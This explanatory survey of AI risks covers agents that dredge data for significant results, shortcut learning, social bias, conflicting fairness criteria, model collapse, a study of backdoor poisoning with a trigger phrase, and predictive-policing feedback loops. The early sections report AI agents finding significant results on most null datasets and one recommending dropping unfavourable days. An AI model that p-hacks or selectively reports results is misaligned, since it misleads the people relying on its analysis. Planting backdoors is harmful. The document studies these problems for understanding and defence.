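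| Agent | Share of datasets with a significant result | Number of independent tests that would give this share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 76 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 15 |

The last column solves 1 − 0.95^m for m, assuming that an agent reports a significant result whenever it finds one. It illustrates the extent of the search but doesn't count the tests the agents ran. If the 18 outcomes were independent, testing them alone would give a 60% chance of at least one significant result, so GPT-6-Luna must also have varied other things, such as which participants it included or which variables it adjusted for.

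The individual analyses were mostly sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran finished programs from a similar experiment on new datasets without effects, the programs found significant results only 4% to 6% of the time, as they should. The problem was choosing the analysis after looking at its result. An expert who reviews only the final program will therefore miss it.

The prompt's wording is close to what a busy manager might type. It arguably encouraged data dredging by asking for a finding without mentioning the option of reporting none, but it also told the agents to explain their choice and discuss how exploratory it was. Some agents tried to correct for multiple tests, but this did not restore the 5% rate because they decided which tests to count after seeing the data.

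The models' behaviour varied more when they analysed data from a famous study of minimum wages and fast-food jobs. GPT-6-Luna was 1.7 times as likely to select its original analysis when the data made that analysis look at least as significant as it had at first. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no such tendency, and declined to lead with the most striking result because "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". Yet it reported significant results on 74% of the datasets without effects, so good conduct on one task is weak evidence of good conduct on another.

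Gunsilius and colleagues propose a remedy that would be impractical with human analysts. They reset the agent, give it many random parts of the data, and record how much more often it selects the same analysis when the result looks favourable. They correct the original p-value by multiplying it by this ratio. In an analysis of immigration and support for welfare, the ratio was 2.42, so a p-value of 0.0123 became about 0.030. On the simulated datasets without effects, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's false positives from 98% to 5%.

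The correction requires hundreds of extra runs for each analysis and misses real effects. When the researchers gave the programme a real effect on employment of 6.2 percentage points, a test planned in advance detected it 79% of the time, while the corrected agent detected it 49% of the time. The method also assumes that the agent would select in much the same way on a smaller sample, which nobody can fully verify.

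Other experiments tested whether users can push agents towards a preferred answer. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao and colleagues, 2026) assigned agents different beliefs and found that they reported opposing conclusions from the same data. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration part of this study and got a similar result with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but found no effect with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. GPT-6-Luna was also the model with the 98% rate, so an agent can dredge data even when a user's politics don't affect its conclusions.

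Bias can also enter after the calculations. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told two agents to choose the defensible approach whose result was closest to a given hypothesis. The distribution of estimates barely changed, but one agent reached a different verdict on whether the evidence supported the hypothesis. A user who read only the conclusion would not notice that the numbers were almost the same.

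Evidence from ordinary business use is less systematic. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on live users. In some sessions, the agent recommended removing days with unfavourable results. One user asked it whether any seven-day period showed a significant effect. Checking the four separate weeks of a 28-day test already gives a 19% chance of a false positive, and checking all 22 overlapping seven-day periods raises this further. The operators now audit completed sessions for such requests.

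### What the safeguards cost

*Preregistration* means publishing the hypothesis and the analysis plan before seeing the data, which fixes m in advance. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart disease trials funded by a US health institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome beforehand. Treatment and trial methods also changed over those years, so registration may not account for the whole drop, but it is hard to explain if all the earlier analysts kept to a single planned test.

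Preregistration takes time and gives researchers less flexibility. They can still report an unexpected pattern, but only as a hypothesis for another study. Preregistration is also weak when the data already exist, because nobody can prove that an analyst had not looked at NHANES before filing her plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) raises the same difficulty for research that uses language models, for instance to label thousands of texts. A researcher can try many prompts on a released model and then register the one that worked. The paper proposes registering a plan for the next model, which nobody outside its developer can have tried yet, and waiting for its release to run the study.

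*Held-out data* let an analyst explore one part of a dataset freely and then test the resulting hypothesis once on the other part. Splitting the data reduces statistical power, the probability of detecting a real effect. If a test on all the data has 80% power, a test on a random half has about 51%. This loss matters little to an online shop with millions of customers, but it may make a study pointless for a disease with 60 known patients.

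*Replication* means repeating a study on new data. A false positive has only a 5% chance of being significant again, and a smaller chance of being significant in the same direction. In 2015 a large collaboration of psychologists reported repeating 100 published studies. Results were significant in 97% of the originals and 36% of the replications. A single failed replication does not refute a finding, since a test with 80% power misses one real effect in five. Replication is also the most expensive safeguard. A project to repeat experiments from 53 prominent cancer papers took eight years, cost about $2 million, and completed experiments from only 23 of the papers.

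Journals can apply simpler checks. Suchak and colleagues recommend that editors treat single-factor studies of complex diseases as a warning sign and that data providers register each user's purpose. The *Journal of Global Health* has issued *Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories*, which cite the study of 341 papers as one reason for concern. Stricter checks will delay some honest work, and researchers whose papers are rejected may submit them elsewhere.

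### From a false finding to a patient or a policy

Most false findings probably harm nobody because few people read them, but they become dangerous when others build on them. Reviewers combine a false finding with similar papers, a committee cites the review in a guideline, and doctors follow the guideline without seeing the original analysis. Yoo and Ioannidis warn that analyses of large datasets increasingly inform guidelines, and that some people want them to replace randomised trials. *Enhancing the utility of exploratory ‘factors associated with’ studies*, which defends exploratory research in mental health, concedes that overstated findings can shape policy and leave patients worse off.

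Data dredging affected policy through the work of Brian Wansink, a food researcher at Cornell University. His team claimed that small changes, such as giving vegetables attractive names, led children to eat better. A US government programme adopted these ideas, as did almost 30,000 schools. Investigators later found that his team had often divided and reanalysed data until a result became statistically significant. Journals retracted 18 papers, and Wansink resigned. Dredging was only part of the problem, because some of the school studies also had plain errors in their data. The harm was mostly wasted money and effort.

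An older case, which did not involve AI, shows more clearly how data dredging can affect patients. In 1978 a Canadian trial of 585 people at risk of stroke found that aspirin helped overall. When the researchers separated the results by sex, they saw a large benefit in men and none in women. In 1980 US regulators approved aspirin for this use in men only. Later trials with many more women found that they benefited too, and in 1998 the regulators extended the approval to them. For 18 years the official advice rested partly on a subgroup too small to support it. Nobody has established how many women had strokes that aspirin would have prevented.

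## Spurious correlations and inherited social bias

Aspirin's apparent failure to help women was a chance pattern that disappeared in larger trials. But many patterns that mislead machine learning systems are real associations in the training data, so more data of the same kind will only confirm them. Thomas (2026), in *Risks and Limitations of AI in the Life Sciences*, warns that a large dataset can mislead when its errors are systematic rather than random. For example, lupus takes an average of six to eight years to diagnose, so medical records leave out many people who have it, and a model trained on those records will underestimate how common it is.

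It helps to separate three things that a model can pick up from such data:

- A *shortcut* is a decision rule that exploits a spurious correlation, one that holds in the training data but not where the model must work. If a hospital's doctors place a ruler beside suspicious moles, a classifier can score well there by detecting rulers.
- A *proxy* is something measurable that stands in for something else. An input can be a proxy, as a postcode often is for ethnicity. So can the target, as when an insurer predicts patients' costs because it has no direct measure of their health.
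- An *accurate record of past discrimination* describes unfair decisions correctly. An explainer from the World Economic Forum (2019) imagines a bank that has given fewer loans to women and minorities. A model that learns from the bank's files can predict its past decisions well and recommend more of the same.

Testing at another hospital could reveal that a model relies on the ruler, but testing the bank's model on next year's loan decisions would not reveal its flaw, because it would score well if the loan officers still discriminated. The model predicts the officers' decisions, when the bank needs to know who will repay.

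### Birds and backgrounds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created Waterbirds, a standard test for shortcuts, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. A classifier has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land.

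Suppose one model uses only the background and another uses only the bird. The bird is harder to classify, and the second model is right 90% of the time on any background.

| Test pictures | Background model | Bird model |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the training set | 95% | 90% |
| Each type of bird equally often on land and water | 50% | 90% |
| Only mismatched pictures | 0% | 90% |

A developer who tests both models on a random sample of the original data will pick the background model. Training also favours that model, because it minimises the average loss and mismatched pictures make up only 5% of the cases.

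Using both clues does not solve the problem. Suppose the two types of bird are equally common, the clues are independent within each type, and a picture shows what looks like a landbird on water. The water multiplies the odds of a waterbird by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and the bird's appearance divides them by 0.9/0.1 = 9. The odds are therefore about 2 to 1 in favour of a waterbird, so "waterbird" is the best answer for pictures with the training set's mix of birds and backgrounds. It becomes a bad answer only when that mix changes, and the average loss does not account for such a change.

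Large networks can also memorise the exceptions. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary network classified every training picture correctly, including those 56. On new pictures, its accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% for the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

### Training for the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues' remedy, *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

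min over θ of max over g of E_g[ L(θ, x, y) ]

Here g is a group, such as waterbirds on land, and E_g is the average over that group. The formula resembles the one for adversarial training, except that the maximum is over groups instead of over small changes to a picture. The software gives each group a weight and raises the weights of groups with high losses, so those groups count more in later training steps.

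Group DRO did not work reliably at first. A network that has memorised its training set has almost no loss in any group, which leaves almost nothing for the method to correct. On a set of celebrity portraits, where the task was to recognise blond hair and few of the blond people were men, accuracy in the worst group stayed at 41.1%. Sagawa and colleagues then made memorising harder by penalising large parameters or stopping training early, which made group DRO much more effective.

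*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes a remedy that needs less computation. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on pictures in which every bird matched its background. Its accuracy in the worst group was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had therefore learned to recognise the birds but was giving too much weight to the background. A network's last layer sets these weights when it combines the features from earlier layers to produce an answer. They discarded that layer and fitted a new one on a small set of pictures with equal numbers from each group, which takes minutes.

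The table gives accuracy in the worst group before and after each remedy. In the third task, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcut is to treat words like "never" as a sign of contradiction.

| Task | Group DRO (Sagawa and colleagues) | Last-layer retraining (Kirichenko and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% → 91.4% | 74.9% → 92.9% |
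| Blond hair in portraits | 47.8% → 88.9% | 46.9% → 88.3% |
| Pairs of sentences | 66.4% → 77.7% | 65.9% → 74.7% |

As with adversarial training, the gain had a cost: average accuracy on Waterbirds fell by about four percentage points with either method.

Both methods require somebody to suspect the right shortcut, label examples by group and have enough examples of the rare groups. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested them with only eight training pictures from each mismatched group. In one task, a network had to judge the brightness of a small square, and the brightness of the background matched it in 98% of pictures. The network's accuracy was 97.5% on similar pictures, 51.1% on balanced ones and 1.8% in the worst group, close to the 98%, 50% and 0% expected of a network that used only the background.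 Last-layer retraining raised the worst group's accuracy only to 4.8%, and group DRO raised it to 50.3%.

Part of the difficulty was choosing good settings for each method. The validation set had two pictures from each mismatched group, so measured accuracy in each of these groups could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The method that did best, at 88.3%, adds altered pictures designed to change the network's answer. Bender helped invent that method, so an independent test would be valuable.

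Other results also call for caution. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) applied last-layer retraining to photographs of skin lesions, some with a coloured patch on the skin. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64% to 86%, but the paper questions whether the retrained model had stopped using every unwanted feature. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) found that last-layer retraining did much worse on a set of coloured digits when the examples within a group changed. It also notes that Waterbirds labels three species of landbird as waterbirds. Some newer methods try to find the groups without group labels. The one in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) beat ordinary training on almost every benchmark, but on one benchmark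 it did worse than methods that use some group labels.

### Chest X-rays that reveal the hospital

Real shortcuts are harder to spot than a water background in photos of waterbirds. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH, so a network could use an X-ray's source to help predict its label. A network trained on data from both sites had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two sites together, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University's hospitals, which weren't in the training data.

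The same network scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones. It did better on the mixture because recognising the hospital helped there. Most patients with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and most without it came from the NIH, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of X-rays from these two sites. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other regions also revealed the hospital.

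Zech and colleagues then selected patients so that only the difference in pneumonia rates between Mount Sinai and the NIH varied. When both sites had a rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on the mixture and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the mixture and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the original drop, which could also reflect different patients or labelling rules. The Indiana figures are imprecise because they are based on only 39 cases of pneumonia.

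The network trained on both hospitals did better in Indiana than the networks trained on only one, which scored 0.725 and 0.756, so combining the hospitals was not necessarily a mistake. The shortcut made the test result misleading, but the network had also learned something about pneumonia.

Training and testing a network within one hospital does not rule out shortcuts. Mount Sinai's emergency department and its wards used different scanners, and a network could tell their portable X-rays apart perfectly. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a network could use the source of an X-ray as a clue to the diagnosis. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs show the chest tube that doctors inserted to treat the collapse. A network that detects tubes might do well at every hospital and still miss patients who have not yet received treatment.

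During the COVID-19 pandemic, developers quickly built many systems to detect the disease from chest X-rays. They often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and those of other people from another, so a network could use any difference between the collections as a shortcut. In 2021 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee rebuilt systems of this type. Their AUC was above 0.99 on new X-rays from the same collections but below 0.8 on X-rays from elsewhere. The networks responded to text markers at the edges of the pictures and to the position of patients' shoulders, as well as to the lungs. Also in 2021, Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on detecting COVID-19 from chest scans and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. In some of the datasets, the pictures without COVID-19 came from young children, so a network could have scored well by telling adults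 from children.

### Underspecification

Whether a network takes a shortcut can depend on chance. Let a = 1 if a bird looks like a waterbird and −1 if it looks like a landbird, and let b = 1 if the background is water and −1 if it is land. A model answers "waterbird" if w₁a + w₂b is positive. If the bird matches the background in every training picture, a always equals b, and only the sum w₁ + w₂ affects the loss. The weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7) then perform identically in training and on a test set drawn at random from the same data. But for a waterbird on land, where a = 1 and b = −1, they give 0.8 and −0.4, so the first model correctly answers "waterbird" while the second answers "landbird".

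Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, called this problem *underspecification* in 2020. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the ordinary test but behave differently in use. They trained the same networks repeatedly, changing only the random starting point. The resulting models scored almost equally on ordinary tests, but their accuracy varied much more on retinal photographs from a type of camera absent from the training set. A skin classifier's accuracy varied similarly for some skin types. The lymph node classifiers whose results at a new hospital differed from run to run probably had the same problem.

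A developer can train several versions of a model and keep the one that does best on a test of the suspected weakness, such as photographs from another camera. This is much cheaper than collecting a new training set, but it only helps with weaknesses that somebody thought to test for.

### Advertisements, faces and health costs

Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, documented a well-known early case of the social bias that concerned Marcus and Davis. In 2012 she searched for 2,184 personal names and recorded the advertisements that appeared. Many were for Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records. On the Reuters website, 60% of the company's advertisements for first names given mostly to Black children suggested an arrest record, compared with 48% for names given mostly to white children. An advertisement could suggest an arrest even if the person had never been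 arrested.

Sweeney's 2013 study could not establish the cause. The advertiser told her it had supplied the same advertising texts for both groups of names. Google's software showed texts more often if people clicked on them, so it may have reproduced its users' prejudices. In 2019 Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues found that Facebook showed some job and housing advertisements to audiences that differed by race and sex, even when the advertiser had not asked for this. Facebook's owner, Meta, settled a US government lawsuit in 2022 and agreed to build a system to reduce such differences for housing advertisements.

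In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The test pictures showed 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women but less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one public collection of faces and 86% of another, which suggests that developers had too few pictures of darker-skinned people to train on. The companies had not published their training data, so this explanation remained unproven.

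All three companies released new versions within months. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2018, error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Amazon's program, which the original study had not covered, had an error rate of 31.4%. Public criticism apparently influenced the companies it named more than their competitors. But the companies knew which photographs to expect, so part of the improvement could be specific to that test. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw its gender-guessing feature.

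Bias in a health care program probably affected people's lives more than the better-publicized cases involving faces and advertisements. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a program that American hospitals and insurers used to select patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future medical costs and did not use race as an input. At the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had on average 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Health systems had spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. Because the program predicted costs, this lower spending made Black patients look healthier than they were.

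The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking its accuracy would have revealed no problem. The mistake was to use cost as a proxy for need. If the program had given equally ill patients the same priority, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those selected automatically, instead of 17.7%. The researchers worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced their measure of the bias by 84%. That figure comes from a test on records, and nobody has shown how much the new version changed patients' health. In 2024 the US government issued a rule requiring many health providers to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination from such tools.

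None of these programs was a powerful general system. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) examined more than 200 incidents and concluded that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities.

### Language models in hiring and medicine

Audits of language models usually change a person's name or description and keep everything else the same. Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 fictitious résumés for entry-level jobs. The models gave women slightly higher scores than white men with the same qualifications, and Black men slightly lower ones. The researchers estimated that these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. An individual applicant could not detect an effect of that size, but it could affect thousands of people if many employers used the same model.

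Results also depend on how the auditor words the task. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks added realistic details to hiring prompts, such as a description of the company and an instruction to select only the best candidates. Models that had seemed fair in simpler tests then favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points. Telling the models not to discriminate did not reliably prevent this. A favourable result from a simple test is therefore weak evidence about a real recruitment system, and the bias may not run in the direction that historical discrimination would suggest.

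Human review may not correct such biases. Kyra Wilson and colleagues reported in 2025 that 528 people who chose job candidates with the help of a simulated AI tool tended to adopt its racial preferences. When the bias was severe, they followed the tool up to about 90% of the time. The experiments with deliberately wrong advice showed the same overreliance, but participants in this study could not look up a correct answer afterwards.

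Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's description. The models recommended mental health assessments for some groups of gay and transgender patients six to seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as having high incomes. Income is not a medical reason to order a scan, though some differences between groups can be medically justified, for instance where a disease is more common in one group.

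The models in these audits are no longer current, but biased judgements may well persist, since Queen and Zou found that faults of this kind are slow to disappear.

### Removing the protected attribute

Deleting race or sex from the data often fails to remove the bias because other inputs contain much of the same information. Suppose a bank has two equally large groups of applicants, A and B, who are equally likely to repay, but its officers approved 60% of group A and 40% of group B. If 90% of group A live in the north of the city and 90% of group B live in the south, the approval rate was 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% in the north and 42% in the south.

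A model given only applicants' locations will learn the approval rates for the north and the south. If the bank then approves everyone whose predicted chance of approval is above 50%, it will accept all northerners and no southerners, and therefore 90% of group A and 10% of group B. The gap between the groups grows from 20 percentage points to 80, even though the model never received anyone's group membership.

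Amazon ran into this problem when it tried to build a program to rate résumés. Reuters reported in 2018 that the program had learned from ten years of mostly male applications and gave lower ratings to résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Engineers made the program neutral to such terms but could not be sure it would not find others, and Amazon abandoned the project. AI100's 2021 report *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* describes another résumé program for which the two strongest signs of a good employee were being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school. Both are more common among white American men, though neither is explicitly about race or sex.

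Deleting information from a picture is even harder. In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues showed that networks could identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays with an AUC above 0.9, although radiologists cannot see race in the images. The researchers could not fully explain which features the networks used. Their result shows that information about race is available to a diagnostic network, but not that the network uses it.

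Deleting an attribute such as race also makes bias harder to detect. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare equally ill Black and white patients because the hospital had recorded race. A company can keep the attribute out of the model and still store it for audits, although that creates a privacy risk and some laws restrict it.

### Fairness criteria that conflict

People who agree that a program should be fair may still disagree about what to equalise. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, but only 23.5% of white ones. The developer replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups, and both claims were largely correct.

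They can both be true because the recorded rate of reoffending differed between the groups. Write p for this base rate, PPV for the share of flagged people who reoffend, and TPR for the share of reoffenders whom the program flags. The false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags, is then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If a program has the same positive predictive value (PPV) and true positive rate (TPR) for two groups, but the proportion of actual positives (p) differs between them, its false positive rates must also differ. The only exception of practical interest is a program that produces no false positives. Alexandra Chouldechova published this argument in 2017, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for risk scores.

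Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the program has a PPV and a TPR of 80% in both.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Others flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

An innocent person in group 1 is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group 2. The court could equalise the rates by flagging another 120 innocent people in group 2, but then only half of the flags in that group would be correct. Or it could reduce the false positive rate in group 1 to 5% and keep the PPV at 80%, but the program would then catch only 20% of that group's reoffenders. Flagging equal shares of both groups would also break at least one of the other equalities.

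The conflict is less severe when small differences are acceptable. Andrew Bell and colleagues (2023) found that many models could come close to meeting several criteria at once if the base rates did not differ too much. When they differ widely, the choice of criterion depends on which mistake does more harm. A false positive may keep someone in jail before trial, so a court has good reason to care about the false positive rate. A programme that offers extra medical care does more harm by missing people who need it.

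The base rate of reoffending may be wrong, because courts usually measure it by new arrests. If the police arrest members of one group more often for the same conduct, that group will have a higher recorded rate even if its members commit no more crimes. A program can then satisfy whichever fairness criterion the court chooses and still treat that group unfairly, because each criterion is calculated using the arrest records.

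## The other five risks: feedback, gaming, amplified bias, wrong goals and deliberate misuse

Arrest records can distort the fairness measures that a court calculates from them. If the police use the records to decide where to patrol, they can also distort the next year's records. This second effect is a *feedback loop*, in which a system's outputs shape the data later used to train or judge it. Two of the remaining risks on Marcus and Davis's list are feedback loops, and the other three concern what people do to a system or with it.

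### Training on a system's own output

Small editions of Wikipedia are a good example of the fifth risk. In many languages Wikipedia is one of the largest sources of text, so developers use it to train translation programs. *MIT Technology Review* reported in September 2025 that people who did not speak Greenlandic had filled the Greenlandic edition with faulty machine translations, and that its administrator had asked for it to be closed. Volunteers working in four African languages estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. A program that trains on such pages will learn an earlier program's mistakes as correct usage, although nobody appears to have traced a particular error from one translation program, through Wikipedia, into a later one.

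In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when models are trained on the output of earlier models over many generations. They call the result *model collapse*. The models first lose rare cases, and later their output varies little and barely resembles the original data.

Rare cases can disappear from training data even if every model learns perfectly. Suppose one of 1,000 documents is about a rare disease. A model learns the exact frequency of every topic and writes 1,000 new documents, which become the only training data for the next model. The probability that none of them is about the disease is (1 − 0.001)^1,000, or about 37%. If that happens, no later model can learn about the disease.

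Common topics last much longer. In this example, the chance that two randomly chosen documents are on different topics falls by an average of 0.1% per generation, so it takes about 700 generations to halve. But with no fresh data, the process always ends with one topic. Real models also make errors in learning, which usually add to the damage.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Lower is better. The model trained on real articles had a perplexity of 34. When each new model trained only on the previous one's text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original articles in every generation, performance dropped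 only slightly.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new text on the internet does not replace old text. They trained series of small language models on children's stories. The loss on test stories rose from one generation to the next when each model's stories replaced the previous training data, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones. Models still got worse when trained on an equally large set made up entirely of synthetic stories, so the growth of the training set alone doesn't explain the difference.

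They also proved a version of this result for simple linear models. Call the error of the first model 1.

- If new data replace old data, every generation adds another 1, so the error after 100 generations is 100.
- If the data are entirely synthetic but the amount grows in each generation, generation i adds about 1/i. The error after 100 generations is about 5.2 and keeps rising slowly.
- If synthetic data accumulate alongside the original data, generation i adds at most about 1/i², because its new data are a small part of the total. The error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

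The language models had at most 125 million parameters, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories. For pictures of faces, the error grew slowly even when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared.

Other researchers are less reassured. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one study in which collapse persisted when real and synthetic data were mixed, and another arguing that accumulation only delays it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained on real data alone. The dispute is partly about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count collapse as avoided if the error stays below some limit, so a model can be 64% worse than the first one and still meet their standard.

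The two sides agree that keeping real data helps. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that a high enough proportion of real data is critical for stability. Developers now deliberately train models on synthetic data, usually after filtering it, and no leading model is publicly known to have collapsed. The danger of collapse is probably greatest for languages with few speakers and for rare subjects, where people write little new text and few readers notice mistakes.

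### Gaming

*Gaming* means that members of the public deliberately manipulate the data a system relies on. The classic example is Tay, a chatbot designed to learn from conversations, which Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day users had got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft withdrew it. The company blamed a coordinated attack and said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one. Tay is weaker evidence about learning than people often assume, because some of its worst messages were sentences that users had told it to repeat.

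Manipulating the training data is called *data poisoning*. Unlike an adversarial input, which causes an error when somebody submits it, poisoned data change the model itself and can affect everyone who uses it later. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training text, which would make larger models safer because they train on more text.

In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations reported evidence that attackers don't need to control a fixed share of a model's training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. About 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour at every model size they tested.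 If attackers had needed a fixed share of the text, the largest training set would have required about 43 times as many documents as the smallest. The 250 documents made up roughly 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

The main experiments tested a fairly harmless behaviour, producing nonsense whenever a certain phrase appeared. It isn't clear that so few documents could plant something more complicated, or that the result holds for today's leading models, which have far more than 13 billion parameters. An attacker must also get the documents past the developer's filters, and later training may weaken their effect. But anyone can publish 250 web pages, so a large training set is poor protection.

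Chatbots that search the web are easier to manipulate, because a false page can influence an answer without the chatbot being trained on it. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites, in 33% of its tests. Later that year Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots and found such claims in only 5% of answers. They concluded that chatbots cited these sites mostly when better sources on a subject were scarce, which suggests that obscure subjects are easier to manipulate than popular ones. The two groups used different questions, so the rate for ordinary users could differ from both.

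### Amplified bias and predictive policing

A system can inherit social bias from its data, and feedback can then amplify that bias. Predictive policing software, the most studied example, uses records of past crimes to recommend where officers should patrol.

Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but the police start with 60 recorded offences in district A and 40 in district B. Every day the only patrol goes to the district with more records and adds one record there, so it always goes to district A. After 100 days district A has 160 of the 200 records, or 80%, and after 1,000 days it has 96%. The patrol never visits district B, so the police collect no evidence there that could correct the mistake.

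The result depends on how the police use the records. Suppose the patrol instead chooses a district at random each day, with probabilities proportional to the records. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, compare this to an urn of coloured balls from which someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. District A's expected share then stays at 60%. In any single run, the actual share settles at a level that depends on early luck, usually within about 10 percentage points of 60%. The original bias doesn't grow on average, but the police never learn that the districts are equal.

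Even with this random rule, a small real difference in crime brings back the runaway effect. Ensign and colleagues proved that if officers find a crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, nearly all patrols eventually go to the second. They also simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use. A fair division would have sent 56.7% of patrols to one district, but its share rose to 100%.

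Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because these records do not depend on where officers go. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula puts the first Oakland district's share at about 60%, much closer to 56.7%. When they ran the actual algorithm from PredPol, then the best-known product, it still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes in the data.

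Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that needs no change to the software. If district A receives 90% of patrols and district B 10%, the police keep in the data only 10% of the crimes that officers discover in A and 90% of those they discover in B. If both districts have equal crime, they then contribute equally to the data, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. This works only if officers and residents notice and report crime at the same rate in both districts, which the researchers acknowledge is doubtful.

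Kristian Lum and William Isaac started this debate with a 2016 study in which they ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's drug crime records. According to The Markup (2021), a news organisation, they found that it would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, but they had no actual PredPol predictions to examine. Critics also said that PredPol did not predict drug crime. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that they chose drugs because health surveys measure drug use independently of the police. She also argued that any reasonable model trained on the same records would have made similar predictions.

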